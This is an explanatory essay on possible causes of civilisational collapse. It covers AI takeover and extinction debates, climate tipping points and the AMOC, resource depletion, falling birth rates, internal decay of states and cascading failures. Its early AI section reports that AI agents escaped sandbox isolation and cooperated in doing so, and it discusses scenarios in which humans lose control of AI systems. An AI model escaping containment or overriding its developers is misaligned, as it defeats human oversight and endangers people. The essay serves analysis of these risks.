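Chan and colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, published their paper in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), the paper adds that in some tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

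The paper argues that, because AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of workers to the few thousand people who now work on the most advanced AI. These systems would help to build even better ones. In the extreme case, people could lose control of them, which could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction. The paper presents this as a possibility, and a later InfoCom report lists what could slow or prevent it: a shortage of hardware, work that is hard to automate, and discoveries that become harder to make.

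In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. According to the workshop's report, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and much faster progress, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend partly on how long each new generation of systems takes to build and train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this as a neglected factor, and finds that infinite growth within a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. For example, suppose the first generation takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the last. The total time never exceeds 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so progress becomes unlimited within a year. If training and testing always take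 at least a month, progress stays finite, but there would still be 16 generations in two years, compared with four at a constant six months. Even without infinite growth, governments could have too little time to respond.

This evidence shows that AI systems can escape the limits their developers set and work together while doing so, and that they are getting better at long tasks. It does not demonstrate a path to extinction, because it does not show that they could defeat an organised human response, let alone reach every human being.

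### The dispute over extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. They argue that nobody can choose what such a system will pursue, because developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. In their view, a system with almost any strange goal would take the energy and materials that people need, killing them as a side effect. Nobody can predict its exact method, they say, but a chess beginner can't predict the best program's moves either and can still predict that it will win.

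They add that the safety methods would have to work the first time. Engineers learn to build safe rockets by studying rockets that fail, but a serious failure in a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no one to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results still hold once the system is strong enough to defeat humanity.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, examines whether nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate could kill every human being. The study could not rule out extinction, but found that it would be extremely hard to cause, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. To cause it, an AI system would need that aim, control over important physical systems, the ability to enlist or deceive people, and a way to keep itself running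 after humans were gone. Most of these preparations would take time, during which people could notice and respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the first requirement, because they argue that a system does not need to want to kill anyone. They can also reply that people cannot list every method a more intelligent system would invent. That is true, but it makes their claim very hard to test. If they assume that an ability nobody can describe would overcome every obstacle, no evidence about obstacles can count against the claim.

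In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea of superintelligence. They distinguish what an AI system can do in a test from the power it has in the world, which depends on what people connect it to. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time for ordinary safety engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring, and controls that cut a system off when it misbehaves. They reject plans that depend on making every AI system well behaved, because people can still misuse a harmless system.

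The Hugging Face attack weakens part of this argument. It happened during a company's internal tests, before slow adoption could offer any protection, and the isolation meant to contain the agents failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that one company's controls were poor and that the attack led to corrections, including a pause in some of OpenAI's training. Their argument is still strong for hospitals and power grids, where operators can refuse to connect a system they don't trust. It is much weaker for AI research, where developers have already given the systems wide access and there are few regulators to slow them down.

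Some experienced researchers have become more worried about AI. Paul Christiano had long expected progress to be gradual and safe, but he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind deserves attention, but it is a judgement and adds no new step to the argument that AI could cause collapse.

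On balance, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we may learn little about strong systems by testing weak ones, but this supports caution rather than their near-certainty that everyone would die. The RAND study has the better argument on extinction by known means. It is less reassuring about permanent disempowerment, because a system that controlled the economy and the armed forces could deprive humanity of its future without reaching people on remote islands.

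### Would AI successors continue the civilisation?

If humans died out but AI systems kept the power stations running, made scientific discoveries and explored space, civilisation would have ended by some definitions but not by others.

| What counts as the end | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The death of every human being | Ended | Nobody is alive |
| The loss of political, economic and technical capacity | Probably not ended | Whether the systems can maintain and replace their own machines |
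| Bostrom: the loss of Earth-originating intelligent life or of most of its potential | Open | Whether the systems count as intelligent life and what they achieve |
| Ord: the destruction of humanity's potential, where "humanity" includes any new moral agents it creates | Open | Whether the systems are moral agents |
| Greaves: the loss of most of the future's expected value | Open | How valuable their existence is likely to be |

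Under Ord's wording, which Carlsmith quotes, whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe if AI successors survive depends on whether those systems can be responsible for what they do. Under Greaves's formula, it depends on how much expected value is lost. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind. If there is a 20% chance that the successors' lives would be worth 60, and they would otherwise be worth nothing, the expected value is 12 and the loss is 88. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss, but not if it is 90%.

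In his sixth premise, Carlsmith allows a 5% chance that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe. One hope is that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to pursue what is objectively right. He thinks this is a bad reason for optimism, because a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. The systems might still be conscious and have good lives, but nobody yet knows how to tell.

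He also distinguishes a future that people choose from one that AI systems force on them. Sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and the systems may have fair claims to rights. That could justify choosing to create successors, but not losing control by accident and hoping that whatever replaces humanity is worthwhile.

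## Climate change, resource depletion and population decline

A war or an outbreak begins on a particular day. Climate change, the loss of ecosystems, the exhaustion of resources and falling birth rates do not, so asking how they start tells an assessor little. Four other things matter more: the trend, the threshold beyond which the damage becomes severe or irreversible, society's power to adapt, and the time available. The simplest estimate of the time is

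time = (threshold − present level) / rate of change

If the world is 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation and warms by another 0.25 °C each decade, it will pass 2 °C in 24 years and 4 °C in 104 years. If adapting takes 40 years and starts now, it will finish 16 years after the world passes 2 °C and 64 years before it passes 4 °C.

When assessing the risks from climate change, resource depletion and population decline, some people make the mistake of extending a trend for centuries as if nobody would respond to it, while others make the mistake of assuming that people will respond in time because they did so before.

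### Climate sensitivity and tipping points

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million (ppm). The IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, gives a best estimate of 3 °C for S and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. At 700 ppm, C/C₀ is 2.5 and its base-2 logarithm is 1.32. The eventual warming is then 4.0 °C if S is 3, but 5.9 °C if S is 4.5. Much of it would arrive after the concentration had stopped rising, because the oceans warm slowly.

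*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance that climate sensitivity (S), the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO₂, exceeds 4.5 °C at 18%. That looks high compared with the IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. But the paper is right that high values are more likely than equally extreme low ones, so even moderate emissions could cause severe warming.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which about 2 °C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which does not regrow to its present extent even if temperatures return to present levels. Other simulations suggest that very high concentrations of carbon dioxide might break up low clouds over the oceans, adding about 8 °C of warming. Crossing one tipping point can also make crossing another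 more likely. The evidence is much stronger for the loss of the ice sheet than for the breakup of the clouds, but the ice would take centuries or longer to melt, which gives coastal cities time to build defences or move.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north. The water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Warming and meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. A collapse would cool northern Europe and shift rainfall far beyond it.

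Antena 3's Romanian-language report *Sateliții au detectat schimbări îngrijorătoare în Atlantic*, which draws on *New Scientist*, describes four attempts to measure the trend.

| Evidence | Period | Change in AMOC | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments in the ocean | Since 2004 | Down about 10% | Natural swings can last for decades |
| Sea-surface temperatures | Since the 1950s | Down 15% | Winds or clouds could also have cooled the sea |
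| Heat released to the air, partly from satellite data | Last 30 years | Down 14% | Still under peer review |
| Heat released to the air, from reconstructions of past weather | 1963–2017 | No decline | Old observations are patchy |

Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, conclude from many lines of evidence that global warming has already slowed the circulation, though they are unsure by how much and since when. Their conclusion is reasonable, because three of the four results in the table support it and each of the three is subject to different errors. However, it does not establish how close the circulation is to collapse.

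The usual estimate of the warming needed to collapse the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is 4 °C, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. The world has already reached the bottom of that range and, at the rate in the opening example, would reach the top in 264 years. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) argue in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* that there may be no fixed threshold. In the one climate model they used, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose steadily by 0.5 ppm a year, but began to collapse at about 2 °C when it rose by 2.5 or 5 ppm a year. The real concentration has risen by about 2.6 ppm a year since 2015.

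The speed of warming matters in the model because sinking depends on the difference in density between surface and deep water. Slow warming reaches both, so the difference persists, while extra evaporation and retreating sea ice help the surface water to sink. Fast warming makes the surface water less dense before it reaches the deep water. Sinking almost stops about a century before the current becomes very weak, so the current could pass the point of collapse while it still seemed to work. An assessor should therefore measure the time left before the collapse starts, rather than before its effects become visible.

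However, the AMOC collapsed at 2 °C in the model only because van Westen and colleagues had added 450,000 cubic metres of fresh water a second to the North Atlantic, about 65 times the present melt from Greenland. That is close to the amount that would stop the circulation without any warming. They regard the added water as a correction, because climate models probably make the AMOC too stable. With less added water, the circulation recovered under a moderate emissions scenario in which it had collapsed with the larger amount. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the real threshold is 2 °C, though it is good evidence that the speed of warming matters.

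A Danish Meteorological Institute study from October 2026 found no tipping point in a different model. According to Daily Sabah's *Atlantic ocean current could recover if planet cools*, the Atlantic current's flow fell from around 17 million to about 6 million cubic metres a second at 7 °C of warming, then began to recover as soon as the planet cooled. Full recovery could take centuries, and the simulated cooling was faster than today's technology could realistically achieve. Willem Huiskamp of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who was not involved, doubts that the real current is as stable as some models suggest.

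Rahmstorf has raised his estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold from a few per cent to 50% in five years, according to UA.News' *Study records 10% weakening of AMOC in 2004–2026*. That is an expert's judgement, and the two models show how much it depends on the AMOC's stability, which nobody can measure directly. In either case, the damage would build up over decades and fall unevenly. A wider collapse would most likely come through food shortages, with harvests failing in several regions at once and governments responding by banning exports.

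### Two sides with different questions

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected extreme climate change. The IPCC has noted that few studies estimate the total damage from warming of 3 °C or more. In one review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed extreme effects or risks such as famine and conflict in any depth. Kemp and colleagues attribute this neglect to the focus on the 1.5 and 2 °C targets, scientists' fear of seeming alarmist, and the difficulty of studying disasters that spread between systems.

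"Climate Endgame" gives four reasons for concern about climate change: it contributed to past collapses and mass extinctions, it could trigger wars or epidemics, it could cause many systems to fail together, and it could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster. The paper cites an estimate that the annual chance of losing more than 10% of maize production in the four main growing regions rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. It also cites a projection that by about 2070, two billion people could live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29 °C, compared with 30 million today.

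The maize result deserves more weight than the heat estimate, because people everywhere buy maize from the same few exporters. The heat estimate combines a temperature map with a projection of high population growth. It does not account for people moving away, and an average temperature of 29 °C is not lethal in itself.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. MacAskill argues that even 15 °C of warming would probably not make most regions too hot for crops. To cause extinction, climate change would have to destroy food production everywhere, including in cold regions where warming may lengthen the growing season.

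*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) defines collapse as a society losing its capacity to provide security, the rule of law, and necessities such as food and water. It describes three collapse scenarios.

- In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while others largely adapt. Some researchers see the Syrian civil war as an example, because climate change made a drought like the one before it more than twice as likely.
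- In a "broken world", many cities and some states collapse. Others survive, but with lasting shortages of food and water.
- In a global collapse, people abandon nearly all large cities, no working state remains, and the population falls sharply.

None of the three requires extinction. Someone could consistently accept Ord's figure, expect several local collapses and take the possibility of a broken world seriously. Kemp and colleagues ask how bad climate change could become and whether anyone has studied this properly, while Ord and MacAskill ask whether it could kill everyone or end humanity's prospects. Ord agrees that climate change could make other existential risks worse.

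Researchers still disagree over how much to infer from the lack of research. Kemp and colleagues have shown that the worst cases need more study, but a lack of studies does not make those cases more probable, and their paper does not work out a path to extinction. The low estimates are better supported for direct effects such as heat than for war, where the outcome depends on how governments behave.

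Steel and colleagues divide the possible causes in a similar way. Climate change could destroy food and water supplies directly, provoke conflict and export bans that worsen its effects, or leave society too weak to survive an unrelated shock. They note that past collapses rarely resulted from direct climate damage alone and more often had several causes, including political ones. A society may therefore survive a harsh climate if it is well governed, or collapse under a pressure it could have adapted to.

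They also want researchers to study successes. Some cities on sinking land have faced a local rise in sea level as large as those expected from warming, and built sea walls instead of moving. Critics of the extreme scenarios add that cheap solar and wind power make endless growth in coal use implausible. Steel and colleagues reply that governments often break their pledges and that coal use reached a record in 2021. The critics have the stronger argument that emissions won't be as high as in the IPCC's worst pathway. But if climate sensitivity is high, lower emissions could still cause 4 °C of warming, so cheap solar and wind power reduce the danger without removing it.

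### Ecosystem loss

In *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), the economist Partha Dasgupta treats nature as a form of capital. Forests, soils, wetlands and fisheries supply food and clean water, regulate the climate and break down waste. Much of this natural capital has no market price, so people can use it up while their measured income rises. Dasgupta reports that between 1992 and 2014 the value of machines, buildings and other produced capital per person doubled, while the value of natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Produced capital can replace natural capital only up to a point, because factories need water, materials and a tolerable climate.

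This shows that a civilisation depends on nature as a whole, but not how much loss it could survive. Losing all pollinators, for example, would cause widespread malnutrition and ruin many farmers, but most of the world's calories would remain. Most kinds of crop benefit from insects and other animal pollinators, but the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES attributes only 5 to 8% of the world's crop production directly to them. Wheat and rice do not need insects.

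In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza doubt that species loss threatens human existence. They argue that civilisation would survive unless something extreme happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. They worry much more about climate change, the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification, where damage can cause further damage and its effects appear only after a long delay.

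Dasgupta describes no direct path to extinction, so the two works conflict less than they seem to. The reassuring view is weak where ecosystems can fail together. If soils, river flows and fisheries declined in the same regions, each would remove a substitute for the others. An assessor should therefore ask which services support staple foods and drinking water, and whether one cause could disrupt several of them at once, since neither can be determined by counting lost species.

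### World3 and forecasts of scarcity

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model called World3 to study whether growth could continue on a finite planet. The model links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources through feedback loops.

Population and industry grow through feedback loops, as more people have more children and more factories produce the machines for still more factories. Other feedback loops eventually reverse this growth. As the best ores and fuels run out, industry spends more of its output on extraction. Suppose it produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 60, 20 replace worn-out machines, 10 go to extraction and 10 build new factories. If extraction rises to 30 and people still consume 60, only 10 units remain to replace machines that need 20. Industry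 therefore shrinks and produces less the next year.

Farming declines next because it depends on industry for fertiliser and machinery, while pollution damages land and health. Births respond slowly, so the population keeps growing for some time after industry begins to shrink. These delays cause overshoot, which means that by the time shortages are obvious, there are already more people and factories than the remaining resources can support.

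In the standard run of World3, the computer model used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), society makes no major change in behaviour and growth ends in collapse before 2100. Doubling the model's initial resources does not prevent collapse, because industry then grows until pollution causes the decline. The runs that avoid collapse stabilise population and industrial capital early.

Growth in use matters as much as the size of the stock. A stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts only 46 if use grows by 3% a year, since ln(1 + 0.03 × 100) / 0.03 = 46. With the same growth, a stock five times as large lasts 92 years instead of the 500 it would last at today's rate. Forecasters often underestimate supply by treating known reserves as all that exists. Reserves are only the part that companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when prices rise or methods improve.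 World3 has no prices and combines all non-renewable resources into a single stock, which makes it hard to represent a switch from a scarce material to a plentiful one.

In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. The two that fitted best were one that assumes abundant resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one that assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. These two scenarios had barely diverged by 2020, so the data could not show which was more likely.

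Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The new version still shows overshoot and collapse, with most peaks slightly higher and a few years later. But they caution that the model's relationships apply only while growth continues, because economies and societies would reorganise during a collapse.

Both comparisons show that World3 describes the period of growth quite well, which is impressive for a model from 1972. Neither could confirm the decline, because it had not happened. Many models without a collapse could fit the same rising curves. A better test would be to measure whether extraction takes a growing share of the world's output and whether this is reducing investment in replacing worn-out equipment, since that would be evidence for the loop itself.

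In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich declared that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million in that decade. Ehrlich was broadly right about population growth, since the world has gone from about 3.5 billion people to 8.2 billion, but he wrongly expected food production to rise too slowly to feed them. New wheat and rice varieties, together with fertiliser and irrigation, greatly increased harvests. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell sharply in most countries, although mainly after the 1970s.

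Plant breeders had begun developing the new wheat in the 1940s, so farmers already had seed to plant when the danger became obvious. Ehrlich's failed forecast shows that predictions of scarcity must allow for adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can adapt to any shortage at short notice. Modern harvests also depend on fertiliser made with natural gas and on groundwater that some regions use faster than rain replaces it, so trends in both are worth measuring now. Depleted fossil fuels might also make it harder to rebuild after a collapse.

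### The arithmetic of falling birth rates

A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children on average. The extra 0.1 allows for children who die before adulthood and for the slight excess of boys at birth. If fertility stays at f, each generation is f/2.1 times the size of the one before, so after g generations

N = N₀ × (f / 2.1)^g

If women had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be 0.714 times the size of the one before. After ten generations, or about 300 years, a population of 8.2 billion would fall to roughly 280 million (8.2 billion × 0.714¹⁰).

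| Children per woman | People after 5 generations | People after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.4 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1.8 | 3.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 1.5 | 1.5 billion | 280 million |
| 1.0 | 200 million | 5 million |

The formula leaves out the overlap between generations, so the population would actually start to fall later. Many countries already have a fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman or less, but the world average is still slightly above 2.

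A world population of 280 million would be about the same as Indonesia's today. Whether that many people could sustain advanced technology would depend on how many specialists and factories it needs, and on how the population was spread. Ageing would cause problems much sooner. At a constant fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman, each generation of workers has to support an older generation that is 40% larger. That could strain pensions, hospitals and the upkeep of infrastructure, but people would have decades to change retirement, migration and working life.

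Extinction through low birth rates is a very remote prospect. At 1.5 children per woman, a population of 8.2 billion would take about 68 generations, or 2,000 years, to shrink to one person. The average would also have to stay low even though some groups have more children. If 1% of people averaged three children, and all their descendants did the same, that group would grow from 82 million to 2.9 billion in ten generations, while everyone else fell to 280 million. Since replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman, the group would grow only if more than 70% of its children went on to have families as large. Many traditions have failed to retain that many, so recovery is not guaranteed, but it would take only one group that did.

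In 2025, newspapers reported that humanity needs 2.7 children per woman to avoid extinction. The figure comes from *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, a study in *PLOS One* by Diane Cuaresma and colleagues. In their model, chance determines how many children people have, the children's sex and whether they survive. A few childless couples or a run of sons can cause a small group to die out even if average fertility is at replacement level.

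A simpler calculation that follows only mothers and daughters shows why population size matters. Suppose women have one surviving daughter on average, with the number varying at random. The chance that a woman has none is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance that her female line ends within ten generations is 84%. If ten unrelated women found a community, the chance that all ten lines end in that time is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. For 100 women it is about 1 in 30 million. Most female lines die out, but the population stays about the same size because the surviving lines grow.

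The threshold of 2.7 therefore concerns the survival of individual family lines and small isolated groups, such as a few dozen survivors of some other disaster. Cuaresma and colleagues say that countries with many millions of people face no imminent extinction.

### What would have to stay constant

Each of these pressures could end civilisation only if the trend continued and every important response failed.

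| Pressure | What would have to continue | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High emissions, or natural releases of greenhouse gases that replace them | Emission cuts, new crops, migration and the grain trade |
| Ecosystem loss | Decline of soil, water and fisheries on every inhabited continent | Protection, restoration and substitutes for staple foods |
| Resource depletion | Growing use of materials that become ever costlier to extract | Recycling, substitution and lower consumption |
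| Population decline | Fertility below replacement in every large group | Support for families, cultural change and the growth of groups with more children |

Societies have many more chances to reverse population decline than to prevent the loss of an ice sheet. If each generation has an independent 30% chance of restoring fertility to replacement level, the chance that ten in a row fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The chances may not be independent, since a habit of small families could become harder to change, but a later generation can still correct what an earlier one neglected. Once an ice sheet has passed the threshold for irreversible loss, later generations can only adapt to the rising sea, even if they cut emissions to zero.

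## Internal weakness and cascading failures

A drought can destroy one society while its neighbour recovers within a few years. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler describes droughts and other disasters as triggers whose effect depends on what is already happening inside a society. Researchers have traced that weakness to the burden of complexity, to inequality and to a society's age.

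### Falling returns on complexity

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, canals and laws, all of which require food and labour. The first additions bring large benefits because they solve the easiest problems, while later ones take just as many resources and bring smaller benefits.

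In the example below, a kingdom adds five layers of administration. Each uses 10 units of grain a year and brings a smaller benefit than the one before. A drought then destroys 40 units.

| Layers | Total benefit | Total cost | Surplus | Left after the drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 65 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 77 | 30 | 47 | 7 |
| 4 | 83 | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| 5 | 85 | 50 | 35 | −5 |

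The kingdom is too simple to survive the drought with one layer of administration, but with five it spends too much on administration. It could save itself by abolishing the last two layers, but the officials in them would resist, and the problems they handle would return.

Tainter's main cases are the western Roman Empire, the Maya cities and Chaco Canyon in what is now New Mexico. Plunder covered the cost of Rome's early conquests. Later emperors had to pay for garrisons out of taxes, and they stretched this revenue by cutting the silver content of their coins from nearly 100% under Augustus to less than 5% by about AD 270. By the end, Tainter argues, many farmers had little to lose if the empire fell.

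The main objection to Tainter's theory of collapse is that nobody can measure complexity and its benefits on one scale, so a historian can find falling returns in almost any society that collapsed. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had similar institutions and outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. A new technology or source of energy can also raise the returns, as Tainter accepts. The theory explains well why a rich and elaborate state may have little in reserve, but it can't predict when one will fall.

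### Inequality and elite capture

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp argues that societies weaken from within when a small elite takes over the state and uses it to extract wealth from everyone else. In his account, rivals within the elite then fight over the proceeds, and the rest of the population has less and less reason to defend the state. He also argues that more democratic societies last longer.

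Kemp draws on Seshat, a database of 291 polities maintained by archaeologists and historians, and Mortality of States (MOROS), a database of 324 states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) cites one calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person would hold the entire surplus.

A mathematical model in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) supports part of this argument. In the model, factions either accept the existing order or rebel at some loss to themselves. A little discontent is usually harmless, but once enough political inequality has built up, the same discontent can bring the state down suddenly. The state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested how far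 the result depended on their assumptions, not whether it matched real collapses.

Nearly all large pre-modern states were very unequal, so high inequality alone cannot explain why one fell after 50 years and another after 500. To show that inequality caused collapses, researchers would need to measure it repeatedly in many states and find that it rose before collapses and did not rise in states that survived. Decline could also increase inequality, for example when farmers lose their land in a famine. Kemp's mechanism is plausible, but evidence that inequality often came before collapse does not establish how much it contributed.

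### Do states grow weaker with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues used both databases to test whether states become more likely to fail as they age. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk of ending did not change with age. In the larger databases, the risk rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years.

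Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and institutions that serve only a few. The processes Tainter and Kemp describe would also have time to build up over the first two centuries, but we cannot tell from the lifespans alone which process was at work.

The most serious objection is that some states are missing from the data. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) points out that a state that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace, or historians may class it as a revolt. Most of the Seshat data is also recorded at 100-year intervals, which makes short-lived states easy to miss.

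Suppose 1,000 states all face a constant 0.5% annual risk of ending. About 222 end in their first 50 years and 173 in the next 50. If researchers find a fifth of the first group and half of the second, they record 44 early failures and 86 later ones, so the risk seems to rise with age although it never changed. Wand fitted a model of this kind, which did essentially as well as the ageing model on the MOROS data and only slightly worse on Seshat. He presents this as a warning about the data, not a refutation.

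Newer states do not always start out safer. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in modern Africa, finds that in some countries the risk of failure starts high, falls for a time, then rises again as governments lose legitimacy. More than 70% of these countries have serious or extreme state fragility.

The figure of 200 years is the lifespan of a state, not of a civilisation. In these databases, the end of a state may mean anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government, writing and much of the population. Chinese dynasties rarely lasted more than 300 years, yet Chinese writing, cities and farming continued under the next dynasty. Industrial society is about 200 years old, but these data give no reason to think it is due to end.

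### A civilisation without neighbours

Historical states that failed usually had neighbours. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates how such states grew and collapsed in the Old World. In the model, 30% of states break down from inside, as the population grows and too many members of the elite compete for positions. Growing rivals annex the other 70%. The largest empires all break down from inside, because few rivals are strong enough to invade them.

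A global civilisation has no outsiders who could conquer it, or who could feed its people and restore its government if it fails. Tainter argued in 1988 that a modern state can no longer collapse alone, because other states would prop it up or absorb it, and that the next true collapse would therefore be worldwide.

People have also lost much of their ability to leave a failing society. A farmer in an ancient state could often move beyond its reach and keep growing the same crops with the same tools. A modern farmer needs fuel, fertiliser and seed from companies that depend on the same banks, ports and data networks as everyone else. These systems have become more interconnected, and the world relies on fewer varieties and suppliers of many goods than it once did, so a single fault can now affect most of humanity.

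### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is a chain in which the failure of one system causes others to fail. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. One initial failure leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the total is 2. If k is 0.9, it is 10, and if k is 0.99, it is 100. At k = 1 or above, the cascade has no built-in limit and stops only when it runs out of things to break or when somebody intervenes. The number k plays the same part here as R does in an epidemic.

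A small reduction in k lowers the expected total much more when k is high. Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the total from 10 to 5, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the total only from 2 to about 1.7.

Assessors can easily underestimate k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, because most cascades stay small even in a fragile system. If further failures happen independently and at random, then with k = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others. Even with k = 1.1, about 82% of cascades die out without intervention. An operator could see several cascades die out in a row and conclude that the system was safe.

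Studying each sector separately is another common mistake. Suppose each failure in a power network causes an average of 0.6 more in the same network, and the same is true of a communications network. In either sector alone, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 2.5 failures, including the first. If each failure also causes an average of 0.3 failures in the other sector, k, the average number of further failures each one causes, rises to 0.9 and the expected total to 10. If it causes 0.5 in the other sector, k is 1.1 and the expected total has no limit, even though each sector would still look safe if studied alone.

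The value of k also changes during a crisis. It falls when engineers isolate the damage, and it rises as backup batteries run down and repair crews run out of parts.

### From power to food

In a power grid, the current from a failed line moves to other lines, which may overload and switch off in turn. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept alarms from sounding in the control room. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Communications usually fail a few hours into a blackout, when the batteries at phone masts run down, which makes it harder for grid operators to coordinate repairs. Software can also spread a fault while the power is still on. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

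Failures spread through finance in a similar way. A bank that needs cash sells assets, which lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold them. Lenders then stop trusting one another. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, credit became scarce even for sound companies, and the volume of world trade fell by about 12% the following year.

Trade can stop at a few narrow points. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021 and held up billions of dollars' worth of goods. Such a delay affects factories that keep little stock within days. Fear can disrupt food markets even without a shortage. In 2007 and 2008, several governments restricted rice exports to protect their own people, importers rushed to buy, and the world price roughly tripled despite a good harvest.

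All these cascades stopped within days, months or a few years because people intervened. Engineers restarted power stations, central banks lent money, and exporters reopened their markets. These cases show that failures spread from one system to another, but each time most of the world still had working power, transport and government to use in repairing the damage.

### A severe solar storm

A long power cut would remove much of that capacity to repair. The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged particles. When one hits Earth's magnetic field, it causes a geomagnetic storm, which drives electric currents through long power lines and into the large transformers that change the voltage. These currents can destabilise the grid and overheat transformers beyond repair.

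The strongest geomagnetic storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of the chance of another one per decade vary widely. Pete Riley, a space scientist, put it at 12% in 2012. In 2017, he and Jeffrey Love got 10.3% when they fitted past storms with a statistical curve that makes extreme storms relatively common, and 3% with one that makes them rarer. David Moriña and colleagues (2019) estimated 0.46% to 1.88%.

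| Estimate | Chance per decade | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | 72% |
| Riley and Love, extreme storms more common | 10.3% | 66% |
| Riley and Love, extreme storms rarer | 3% | 26% |
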